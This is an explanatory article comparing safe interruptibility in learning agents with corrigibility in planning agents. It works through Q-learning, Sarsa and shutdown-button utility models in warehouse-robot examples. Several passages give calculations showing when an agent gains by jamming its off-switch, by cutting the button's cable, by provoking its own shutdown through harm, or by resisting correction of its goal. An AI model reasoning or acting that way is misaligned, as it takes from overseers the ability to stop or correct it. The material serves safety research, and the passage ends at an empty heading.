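# Safe interruptibility in learning agents and corrigibility in planning agents: which is the hard problem?

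## Two problems with stopping an AI system

Safe interruptibility and corrigibility are two properties AI safety researchers want in systems that people may need to stop, and they address different problems. Safe interruptibility applies to systems that learn by trial and error, and means that interruptions, however frequent, leave no lasting bias in what the system learns. Corrigibility is a disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown, without deceiving the people in charge or weakening their means of control. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute co-wrote the 2015 and 2016 papers in which the two ideas took shape.

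*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1, since fetching matters more. It rains half the time. When the robot is caught outside in the rain, its overseer (the person or system entitled to interrupt, correct or shut down an agent) stops it and carries it in, and the robot earns nothing for the trip. Going out therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, while sorting still earns 0.6. So the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although the overseer meant only to keep it dry. The robot doesn't need any notion of a button to learn this. Past interruptions lowered the reward it collected outside, so it now goes where the reward is higher.

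Suppose a different robot in the same warehouse has never been stopped, but can predict that the person standing by the button may press it. It expects to fetch ten boxes in an afternoon if left running, and sees a 50% chance that the overseer will stop it for the afternoon before it fetches the first. It could jam the button in the time it takes to fetch one box. It would then fetch 9 boxes, compared with an average of 5 if it left the button alone. A robot that picks the action with the best predicted result will therefore jam the button on its first day.

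An agent can also have a reason to seek shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which sets small test problems for learning agents, argues that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent is indifferent to the button only when it expects a return of exactly zero from carrying on. If it expects more, it gains by blocking the button, and if it expects less, it gains by getting itself switched off. A learner can acquire either habit too, but only through trial and error.

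### What the learner stores

The first robot uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. At each time step, the agent is in a state *s* (say, inside or outside), takes an action *a* (sort, go out, carry), receives a numerical reward *r*, and arrives in a new state *s′*. It chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. An interruption is an intervention by the overseer that makes the agent temporarily follow a different policy, such as standing still.

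A problem is a Markov decision process if the agent can see which state it is in and the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, treats this as the standard case. When there are few states and actions, everything the agent needs fits in a lookup table.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, and that needs a convention for comparing reward now with reward later. The usual one is discounting. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now counts for γᵏ of its face value, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of all these shrunken rewards is the return:

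G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10. The discount matters for stop buttons because at γ = 0 only the present step counts, so no agent would give up a box now to protect nine boxes later.

The table holds action values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows some policy from then on. An agent with an accurate table of the best achievable values can act well without looking ahead, by taking the action with the highest entry in its current row. The table is inaccurate at the start, so the agent usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally tries a random one to find out whether it is better, and it updates an entry after every step.

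Two classic algorithms make that correction in almost the same way. This is Q-learning, in the form that Orseau and Armstrong use:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) )

And this is Sarsa, whose name spells out the five items it uses (state, action, reward, state, action):

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · Q(s′, a′) )

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep most of the old estimate and blend in a little of a new one, in a proportion set by the learning rate α. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, *s′*. The algorithms differ only in how they value that state. Q-learning uses the largest entry in the row for *s′*, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the entry for *a′*, the action the agent actually takes next.

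An interruption affects the update through that one term. Suppose the robot has just walked out of the door and received a reward of 0. Its table lists values of 5 for going out, 6 for carrying a box once outside, and 2 for standing still outside. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The overseer overrides the robot's next action and makes it stand still. Q-learning still uses the 6, so its new estimate is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the entry for going out rises from 5 to 5.04. Sarsa uses the 2, because the robot stood still, so its new estimate is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the entry falls from 5 to 4.68. Over enough rainy days, these interruptions teach Sarsa to value going out less.

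Sarsa is working correctly here. It is an on-policy learner, so it estimates the value of the policy it is following, and that policy now includes an overseer who freezes the robot in the rain. For a robot in that position, the door is worth less. Q-learning is an off-policy learner, which can estimate the value of one policy while following another, so it still estimates the reward the robot could get without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, however often the overseer steps in, it still converges to the policy that would be best if no interruption ever came again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that Sarsa lacks it unless the term in question is changed.

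The effect of an interruption on Q-learning depends on how the overseer interrupts the robot. In the worked example, the overseer changed only the robot's action. In the rain story as first told, the robot tries to fetch a box, and half the time it finds itself back indoors with nothing. Q-learning treats this as part of how the outdoors behaves, so it will learn to avoid the door, just as Sarsa does. Orseau and Armstrong similarly attribute the problem to the robot treating the human's intervention as part of the task, when it should count as something external. Their remedy is to represent the interruption as an action override, which temporarily changes the agent's behaviour but not the environment it learns about.

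### What a planner does that these learners do not

Both update rules change an action's value only after the robot has tried it, so the robot has to go through the door before the door's value can change. A Q-learner could in principle learn to jam the button, but it would first have to jam it by accident, during a random action, and then collect enough extra reward to raise the value of jamming it.

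A planning agent has a model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. If the model is complete and there are few states, the agent can compute the best policy without trial and error. More often, it looks some way ahead, compares the predicted results of its available actions, and picks the best. Either way, it can evaluate an action it has never tried. The model includes the overseer, the button and the weather as further factors that affect how many boxes come in.

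Fixing the learning rule does not help with the second robot because there is no distorted entry to correct. The robot correctly predicts that the overseer may press the button and that jamming the button would lead to more boxes.

Learners and planners overlap more than the two robots suggest. Many planners learn their model from experience, and some agents use the Q-learning update on imagined steps as well as real ones. But foresight gives an agent the options that worry people. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that it is easy to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. In their account, trouble starts when an agent is general and autonomous enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, keeping people away from the button, talking them out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button.

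### The four requirements of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set out four requirements as a minimum:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
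4. The programmers' power to correct it or switch it off survives whatever it builds or rewrites, its own code included, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

This requires much more than leaving the button alone. A robot that was indifferent to whether the button was pressed would not jam it. But it would also keep fetching boxes after the cable to the button had frayed, without telling anyone, which fails the third requirement. If it built a helper to fetch boxes faster and left out the helper's stop button to save time, it would fail the fourth.

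Soares and colleagues also care how an agent meets the requirements on the list. They want an agent that never has an incentive to deceive its programmers. An added rule that held back an agent with that incentive would not satisfy them, because a cleverer agent might find a way around the rule.

Most formal work since then has addressed a narrower problem, the shutdown problem. In a leading version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The shutdown problem leaves out deception and repair, except where they affect the button. The 2015 paper states its own version as five conditions on a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, which the agent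 tries to maximize) in a toy model of a shutdown button. These conditions are easy to confuse with the four requirements above. Nayebi (2026), for instance, treats the five conditions as the definition of corrigibility itself.

### A correct goal or a mistaken one

The 2015 and 2016 papers also make different assumptions about the goal, and this probably matters more than the difference between learning and planning.

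Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that reward functions go wrong, and mention an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. But they set that problem aside. They assume an operator who has designed "a correct reward function for the task", and ask how to keep human interventions from distorting what the agent learns. Under that assumption, safe interruptibility is a sensible goal, because the best policy for the reward is the policy people want. If interruptions on rainy afternoons pull the robot away from that policy, they create a bias that should be removed.

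Soares and colleagues start from the likelihood that the goal is wrong, arguing that programmers become less likely to specify goals perfectly at the first attempt as those goals grow more complex. One of their examples is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design met the search's only requirement, an oscillating signal, by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

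Engineers can throw away an unwanted oscillator, but a capable planner with a mistaken goal is harder to deal with because, by default, it has a reason to keep that goal. If an agent has goal U but its programmers meant to give it U*, it will still compare possible futures by U after it discovers the mistake. A future in which the programmers have switched it to U* will usually score badly by U, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the switch, even though it understands exactly what they intended.

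One of the two assumptions can hold without the other if the warehouse robot's reward is slightly wrong. If the robot is rewarded for every box that crosses the threshold inwards, it may learn to carry the same box out and in all day. The overseer sees this and presses the button. When the interruption ends, a safely interruptible learner returns to the policy that is best for its reward, so it goes back to carrying the same box out and in. It does so by design, because safe interruptibility is meant to prevent interruptions from changing what the agent converges to. The button still stops the robot for as long as somebody keeps pressing it, but the overseer was also objecting to the goal, and the learning rule doesn't take that objection into account.

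The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where three of the four people who wrote *Corrigibility* worked, described the relation in similar terms when it announced the 2016 paper. It called interruptibility an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, the agent's indifference to people overriding its behaviour. Utility indifference, an earlier attempt at a different piece, adjusts an agent's goal so that the agent values shutdown exactly as much as carrying on. In MIRI's account, corrigibility as a whole is mainly for advanced systems whose final goals are incorrect, and it is valuable because it gives people room to get those goals right by trial and error.

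Orseau and Armstrong study when switching an agent off leaves its learning undisturbed. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models a robot and a human who can switch it off, addresses when the robot's best policy is to let the human do so. Showing that an agent meets one of these conditions does not show that it meets the other.

Researchers have given four answers to the question of which problem is harder. Orseau and Armstrong treat interruption as a bias that a suitable learning rule removes, and they offer a result about an idealised agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues think the hard part is the incentive to resist, because an agent can serve almost any goal better by continuing to run, and none of the goal designs they examined met all their conditions. Others think the distinction between learners and planners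 is the wrong one, and that the difficulty depends on whether an agent's training objective gives it credit for avoiding interruptions. The fourth answer is that the difficulty is overstated. In *The Off-Switch Game*, an agent that knows its estimate of utility may be wrong can have good reason to accept the off switch. Thorstad argues that the case for a catastrophic shutdown problem needs further assumptions and much more evidence.

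## The view that interruption is a learning bias that can be removed

In the warehouse story, the interruptions unintentionally changed the robot's task, and the robot learned the changed task correctly. Orseau and Armstrong want it to learn the task the designers wrote. A robot would meet this goal if it never learned about the interruptions, or if it knew about them but acted as if no more were coming.

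Removing the bias is a reasonable goal when the interruptions happen only during training. Engineers who train a Mars rover on Earth may carry it back to its starting point whenever it leaves the test ground. Nobody will do that on Mars, so a rover that has learned to avoid the engineers, or to rely on them, has learned behavior based on interruptions that will no longer happen.

### Deleting the data, or overriding the action

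Deleting every training episode that contains an interruption does not remove the bias. Orseau and Armstrong warn against this method in a footnote that cites *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which gives a small example. An agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to an average reward of 1/2. The second leads to a fork worth 1/3 on average, although its good branch is worth 2/3, so the first action is better. Suppose the overseer interrupts the agent every time it takes the bad branch, and the designers delete those episodes. Only the good branch remains in the data, so the second action appears to be worth 2/3 and the agent switches to it. The agent is then interrupted more often than before, because the designers keep deleting the evidence against the second action. More training doesn't fix this, and the bias persists even if the overseer interrupts the bad branch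 almost every time rather than every time.

In 2015, Armstrong tried giving the agent a compensatory reward that cancels the bias from a single interruption. Soares and colleagues used the same idea to make agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. In the 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong instead change who picks the action, and leave the rewards and records unchanged.

Under such an action override, a second policy controls the robot's actions for a while, and the robot keeps recording what follows from each action. In the warehouse, the overseer no longer carries the robot in but makes it walk in. This adds only a true fact to the robot's records, that walking in without a box earns nothing.

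### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts, which Orseau and Armstrong write as ⟨I, θ, π_INT⟩:

- The initiation function I takes the history *h* (everything the agent has done and observed so far) and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start. It might return 1 when the robot's sensors detect the edge of a cliff, or when a signal arrives from the overseer's remote control. The designers fix these triggers in advance, and the agent need not obey anybody else.
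- The sequence θ gives a number θ_t between 0 and 1 for each time step *t*, and puts an upper limit on the probability of an interruption at that step.
- The interruption policy π_INT is what the agent does instead. It might step back from the cliff, or stop moving altogether.

Together they turn any policy π, the base policy, into an interruptible policy, INT^θ(π):

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t · I(h)) · π(a | h)

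Suppose the overseer has pressed the button, so that I(h) = 1, and θ_t is 0.9. Under the base policy the robot would carry a box, and under the interruption policy it would stand still. The robot then stands still with probability 0.9 and carries the box with probability 0.1. It chooses between the policies independently at each step, so if the overseer holds the button down, the chance that the robot ignores it three times in a row is one in a thousand.

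Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ and I give the probability that the agent switches to the interruption policy once the button has been pressed, not how often somebody will press it. The person, the button and the rain are part of the environment, while θ and I are part of the agent.

The proofs depend on this division. Because the interruptions are part of the agent, the environment is the same with and without them. One well-defined policy would therefore be best if no interruption ever came, and we can ask whether an interrupted learner still finds it. If the interruptions were part of the environment, the best policy would take them into account, as the warehouse robot does when it stays in to sort boxes.

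### Two states, and a reason to avoid one of them

Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with only two states, s₁ and s₂, to show what can go wrong. The agent starts in s₁, where action *a* gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s₂, while action *b* gives 0.9 and keeps it in s₁. In s₂, action *a* gives 1 and action *b* gives 0. Interruptions happen only in s₂, and they force the agent to take *b*. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier.

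Without interruptions, the agent should always take *a*. It then earns 1 at every step, and the return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Now suppose interruptions occur in s₂ at least half the time and the agent keeps the same policy. It still gets a reward of 1 at the first step. At the second step it is in s₂, where it gets 1 at most half the time, so after discounting this step adds at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Even if the agent gets the full 1 at every later step, those steps add only 0.5, so the total is at most 1.75.

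The agent could also take *b* in s₁ forever. It would earn 0.9 at each step, for a return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It would never enter s₂, so it would never be interrupted.

An agent that maximizes reward given the interruptions therefore takes *b*. Orseau and Armstrong call this policy int-optimal. They grant that it seems desirable for a learner to converge to it, since it makes the most of the learner's actual situation. But it also avoids the overseer, and does so for a gain of only 0.05 over the alternative. That gain grows as the button becomes more reliable. If every visit to s₂ set off an interruption, taking *a* in s₁ would be worth at most 1.5, whatever the agent did afterwards.

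A safely interruptible agent therefore goes to s₂, where the overseer keeps stopping it, although it could earn more reward by staying away. The designers accept the lost reward because they believe that *a* is the right action and that the interruptions are temporary or incidental.

### What counts as safely interruptible

The definition compares two futures. Let the agent run for *t* steps, interruptions included, and call the resulting history h_t. Then suppose that the interruptions stop for good. From this point on, the best possible policy would earn a certain return, and the agent's own base policy π would earn another. The base policy is safely interruptible if the gap between them closes in the long run:

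V(best policy, from h_t) − V(π, from h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

Here V is the expected return. The gap must close with probability 1 for every initiation function and every interruption policy, including those of careless or hostile overseers, provided that the designers choose a suitable sequence θ_t that rises towards 1. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a safely interruptible agent as one that can learn even when an operator constantly interrupts it in the worst possible way.

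Orseau and Armstrong also define a weaker version, in which only the gap's average over time has to go to zero. It suits agents that never fully stop exploring and so still take bad actions occasionally.

The optimal policy is safely interruptible by this definition, because if the base policy is already the best policy, the two futures are the same and the gap is zero at every step. Interruptions can still change the agent's situation, but they can't make its policy worse, since it has nothing left to learn.

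The int-optimal policy fails. In the two-state environment it takes *b* in s₁ forever, which is worth 1.8, while the best policy from there is worth 2. The gap is 0.2 at every step once θ_t passes 0.5, which any sequence that rises to 1 eventually does. Since the gap never shrinks, its average doesn't go to zero either, so the policy also fails the weaker version.

Designers could avoid the bias by letting the agent learn the optimal policy without interruption, freezing that policy, and only then adding the button. Orseau and Armstrong accept that this would work, but they are concerned with agents that keep learning as the world changes and that people need to interrupt during that learning.

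### Q-learning, and why its button must sometimes fail

Q-learning passes the test because its update uses the largest entry in the next state's row. An interruption can change what the agent does in that state, but it doesn't change which entry is the largest.

In the two-state environment, the interruptions keep forcing *b* in s₂, and the agent records a reward of 0 each time. The entry for *b* in s₂ settles at 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the entry for *a* at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The agent has correctly learned that *b* is a poor action in s₂, without learning that s₂ is a poor state to be in. In s₁, *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and *b* is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so Q-learning keeps *a*. The figure for *b* is higher than the earlier 1.8 because Q-learning calculates it as if the agent takes *b* once and then returns to the best policy.

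El Mhamdi and colleagues give the reason in a form that is easy to check for other algorithms. Each Q-learning update uses the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Given the state and action, the reward and next state don't depend on θ, because the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Interruptions affect how often the agent updates each entry, but not the value towards which the entry moves.

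How often the agent is interrupted still matters, though, because an entry that the agent never updates stays wrong. Suppose the button works perfectly from the first day, so that every visit to s₂ forces *b*. The agent never tries *a* there, so if that entry started at 0, it stays at 0. Action *b* gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth at most 1.8, so the agent values s₂ at no more than 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. It then values *a* in s₁ at no more than 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, compared with 1.8 for *b*, so even Q-learning learns to avoid the interruptions.

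This is why θ_t has to stay below 1 while the agent learns. The agent must sometimes ignore the button, or it will never find out what would have happened without the interruption. But people want a button that works, so θ_t also has to tend to 1.

Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that do both. On the agent's *n*th visit to a state, it picks a random action with probability c/√n, and the limit on interruptions is θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. Even in the worst case, the agent explores any given action without interruption with probability at least c·c′/(m·n), where *m* is the number of available actions. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies. The entries converge to their true values, the random exploration fades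 out, and the base policy becomes optimal.

With c′ = 1, the button has a 10% chance of failing on the hundredth visit to a state and a 1% chance on the ten-thousandth. An alternative schedule, θ_t = 1 − c′/log(t), rises more slowly, and the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps.

A designer could choose a much smaller c′. With c′ = 0.01, the button works at least 99% of the time from the first visit on, but the agent learns more slowly. Suppose a state has two actions, the overseer always interrupts there, and the agent wrongly prefers the action that the interruption forces. With both constants at 1, the formula guarantees an average of about seven tries of the other action in the first million visits. Lowering c′ to 0.01 reduces that guarantee to less than a tenth of one try. The proof still holds because it allows infinitely many visits, but learning would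 be too slow to be practical.

These figures are for an overseer who interrupts at every opportunity. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use the same kind of schedule, point out that real operators shouldn't do this and that a faster rise in the interruption probability may be acceptable in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability can rise to 1 faster without losing the guarantee.

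### Sarsa, and the change that makes it safe

Sarsa would also reach the optimal policy if nobody interrupted it and its random exploration faded out. But its update uses the action the agent actually takes next, and in an interruptible agent the interruption policy sometimes picks that action. In the long run, Sarsa therefore values the next state *s′* like this:

value of s′ = θ · I(s′) · Q(s′, forced action) + (1 − θ · I(s′)) · (largest entry for s′)

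Sarsa's values themselves depend on θ. As θ rises to 1, the second part of the sum disappears for any state in which the overseer always interrupts, leaving only the forced action. In the two-state environment, that makes s₂ worth at most 0.9 and *a* in s₁ worth at most 1.45, as for the Q-learner with the perfect button. Sarsa therefore settles on *b* and falls short by 0.2 forever, even if it tries every action infinitely often, so it isn't safely interruptible even in the weaker sense. Making a Sarsa agent more obedient also makes it more biased, because forced actions then account for a larger share of its values.

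Orseau and Armstrong make a small repair and call the new version Safe Sarsa. After each step, the agent draws an action from its base policy, the one it follows when it isn't interrupted. It uses the entry for that action in the update, even if it then takes a different action. It can do this at every step, so the update doesn't require information about whether an interruption is under way.

When the overseer froze the warehouse robot just outside the door, Q-learning raised the entry for going out from 5 to 5.04, and Sarsa lowered it to 4.68. Suppose a Safe Sarsa robot has only two actions outside, carrying a box (with an entry of 6) and standing still (with an entry of 2), and picks one at random a tenth of the time. It would carry a box with probability 0.95 and stand still with probability 0.05, so on average it uses 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 = 5.8. Discounting by 0.9 gives 5.22, which raises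 the entry from 5 to about 5.02. This is slightly lower than with Q-learning because of the robot's own random moves, and the difference vanishes as they become rarer.

The proof works for the same reason as the arithmetic. With the forced action gone, θ no longer appears in the expected update, which becomes the ordinary update of an uninterrupted Sarsa agent. That update leads to the optimal values as long as the agent still tries everything often enough.

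Orseau and Armstrong traced the difference between these learners to off-policy and on-policy learning, though later work draws the dividing line elsewhere. They were unsure whether every algorithm can be fixed so easily, and gave the example of policy search, which adjusts a policy directly without first building a table of values. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Orseau co-wrote, grouped policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as algorithms that aren't safely interruptible as they stand but can sometimes be fixed with a simple modification. It also traced a core part of the problem to the data, since an agent whose actions are overridden sees different things than it would have if left alone.

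### What the guarantee covers

These results concern the policy that the learner reaches in the limit. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a small, fully observable environment in which no mistake is permanent. Under those assumptions, the bias from interruptions eventually disappears, but the proofs don't establish how long this takes. Before then, the robot could avoid the door, run into a shelf, or jam the button while exploring at random, and the theorems would still hold.

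Under these schedules, the button is least reliable early in training, which is also when people most need to step in. A small c′ reduces this problem but makes learning worse, as already described. The general definition is even easier to satisfy, because it measures both futures from wherever the agent has ended up. If the environment allows irreversible mistakes, a robot that has driven off a cliff counts as doing as well as possible, since no policy could earn any reward from the bottom.

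The result does remove one reason for an agent to attack the button. Suppose a robot can fetch ten boxes in an afternoon, or nine if it spends time jamming the button. A Q-learner that has converged values the afternoon at ten boxes if it leaves the button alone and nine if it jams it, because its values don't include any interruptions that jamming could prevent. For agents that learn by trial and error, this answers Orseau and Armstrong's opening worry that a learner may come to disable the red button because it expects reward from carrying on.

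The same values also give the robot no reason to protect the button. If the shortest path to the boxes crosses the button's cable, the policy that earns the most reward takes that path, even though the robot's wheels will cut the cable. The robot has converged to the policy that would be best if it were never interrupted again, in which case the cable would be useless, so it can cut the cable without resisting anyone.

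Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge a related gap. If the overseer switches the robot off for an hour every night at two o'clock, people would want it to plan for this and finish or secure its work in time. A safely interruptible robot may start a half-hour job at five to two, because it acts as if it won't be switched off. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

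*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) grouped the 2016 paper with other "indifference" methods, some of which make an agent behave as if an event were certain or impossible. The 2016 method fits that description because its agent behaves as if the next interruption were impossible. Whether this is harmless depends on what the agent could do if it took interruptions into account. A warehouse robot with a lookup table would only time a few jobs badly. Orseau and Armstrong hoped the method would carry over to much more capable agents, and they proved the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

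### How MIRI received the result

The paper received more publicity than convergence proofs usually do. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reported that over a hundred media articles mentioned it. Newspapers wrote of Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues call this description misleading because installing a kill switch is not technically challenging. In their view, the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

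MIRI had a stake in the paper because Armstrong was one of its research associates and it had partly supported the work. In its June 2016 announcement, MIRI called interruptibility one piece of corrigibility and welcomed the paper as "a new angle of attack" on the problem as a whole.

In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2016) described the press coverage as often hyperbolic. But in August, MIRI (2016) listed the positive reactions from the press and from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, among the signs that work on AI alignment was becoming relatively mainstream.

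MIRI's technical assessment was less favourable. Taylor (2016), in the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, credits the 2015 and 2016 papers with designs that can avert particular incentives, such as the incentive to avoid interruption, but adds that the approaches have "major shortcomings", which both papers discuss. According to the agenda, a satisfactory method for switching an agent's objective would give the agent no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. The agent would also want to keep its ability to switch in future, and would hold reasonable beliefs about how its own actions affect the mechanism. Safe interruptibility, judged by the same standard with overrides in place of new objectives, does well on the first requirement but does little to meet the other two. The robot that cuts the cable has no incentive to preserve the mechanism, and an agent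 that acts as if interruptions never come isn't acting on a reasonable belief about them.

In *2016 in review*, published in March 2017, MIRI rated its 2016 progress on error tolerance, the category that included its corrigibility work, as "limited". It had predicted "modest" progress. The review lists *Safely Interruptible Agents* among the year's conference publications but not among its examples of work on error tolerance, even though the June announcement had called it a paper on error-tolerant agent designs. The omission may mean little, since the list of examples was short and wasn't presented as complete. But nobody at MIRI seems to have thought that the paper changed the overall state of work on error tolerance.

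Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives the fullest objection to this view. It describes interruptibility as "a restricted analogue of the shutdown problem", restricted because Orseau and Armstrong consider agents that neither reflect on themselves nor rewrite their own code. The entry agrees that Q-learning meets their definition, but objects to how it does so. The Q-learning update assumes that the agent will always take the best action next, so the agent can't come to expect an interruption, however many it has been through. Arbital calls this a kind of blindness, and considers it unlikely that a generally intelligent system would share it. Such a system would understand that being switched off means achieving less of its goal, and could work this out before it had ever been switched off.

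## The view that the incentive to resist shutdown is the hard problem

A general agent of the kind discussed on Arbital needs only one calculation to conclude that it should resist shutdown, the same one that led the second warehouse robot to jam its button. Suppose continuing is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, the button has an even chance of being pressed, and disabling it reduces the value by 1. Disabling the button then has an expected value of 9, and leaving it alone has an expected value of 5. None of these numbers comes from past interruptions, so a learning rule that removes interruption bias does not change them.

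The same calculation works for other values. If V is the value of carrying on, S the value of shutdown, p the chance of a press and c the cost of disabling the button, the agent disables it whenever

p × (V − S) > c

If the agent has 10 at stake and must give up 1 to disable the button, it tolerates a chance of a press of up to 10%. The threshold falls as the stakes rise, so an agent with 1,000 at stake disables the button once that chance passes one in a thousand, even if the overseer rarely presses it. The same incentive arises for almost any goal that shutdown would get in the way of. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

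A Q-learner with a lookup table, trained with action overrides, leaves the button alone because it acts as though p were zero. But if a press is a state transition in the environment that ends the task with no reward, a Q-learner that has tried both actions often enough will learn values of about 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it, so it will disable the button, as the planner does.

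Planning alone doesn't cause the problem either. MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, plans many moves ahead, yet Thornley uses it as his example of an agent that people can reliably shut down. It has no information about the possibility of being switched off and no way to prevent it. Thornley worries about agents that have a goal, have information about the shutdown button, and can interfere with its use.

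### One goal for running and one for stopping

An obvious response is to make shutdown worth more than 0 to the agent, which might remove its reason to disable the button. Soares and colleagues examine this idea in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, then takes a final action. It assigns each possible first action a probability that a press will follow.

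The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N is for normal operation, and it may contain mistakes. U_S is for shutdown, and pays a constant c_high if the agent's final action is to shut down and a smaller constant c_low if it does anything else. The simplest combination switches between the two:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S if somebody does

Soares and colleagues want a combined function U that meets at least five conditions:

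1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The first condition is easy to meet, since c_high is larger than c_low. But c_high also affects the agent's first action, before anyone has pressed the button. An agent maximizing U_S alone would make the same choices if the programmers added 100 to both constants. Once they combine U_S with U_N, the size of c_high determines how shutdown compares with carrying on.

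In the earlier example, leaving the button alone is now worth 5 + 0.5 × c_high, and disabling it is still worth 9. The agent therefore disables the button if c_high is below 8. Soares and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever the agent can pay a cost to make a press less likely. In their formula, the agent prefers to interfere if

c_high < v − (q / δ) × χ

Here v is the value of continuing after the agent has interfered, q is the probability that the button is not pressed if the agent leaves it alone, δ is how much interfering raises that probability, and χ is the utility the agent loses by interfering. With v = 9, q = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and χ = 1, the threshold is 8, as above.

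If c_high is too large, the agent seeks shutdown. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of utility to raise the chance of a press from 50% to 90%, perhaps by alarming the programmers. Doing so is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c_high, which exceeds the value of leaving the button alone once c_high passes 10.25. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous. Because the programmers want the button so they can stop harmful behavior, an agent that can't reach it might deliberately do harm to make them press it.

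This agent leaves the button alone when c_high is between 8 and 10.25. The natural choice is c_high = 10, the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. But the safe range shrinks as the penalty for interference falls. If the penalty for either kind of interference is 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from 9.8 to 10.025.

A fixed payoff also stops working when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If c_high stays at 10 and the warehouse robot discovers that it could fetch 20 boxes in the afternoon, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and disabling it is worth 19, so the robot disables it. If instead a wheel breaks and the robot can expect only 2 boxes, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and provoking a press is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, so the robot provokes a press. The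 payoff would have to rise and fall with the robot's expectations. Utility indifference is meant to adjust it this way, but it also fails some of the five conditions.

Programmers could also penalize the agent for deception or for blocking the button. Soares and colleagues make the same objection to this as to other added rules, which is that the agent would look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They think building a system that searches for ways around the penalty is a mistake, even if it never finds one.

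The model assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and can predict how its actions affect the chance of a press. A tabular Q-learner trained with action overrides can't predict this. Its values don't include the chance of a press, so changing c_high wouldn't affect them. The model also assumes that U_S can be written down. Standing still is probably good enough for the robot with a lookup table, but Soares and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for an advanced agent. If such an agent is halfway through constructing a building when it is told to shut down, stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and taking the building down could keep parts of the agent running for days.

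### Thornley's conditions

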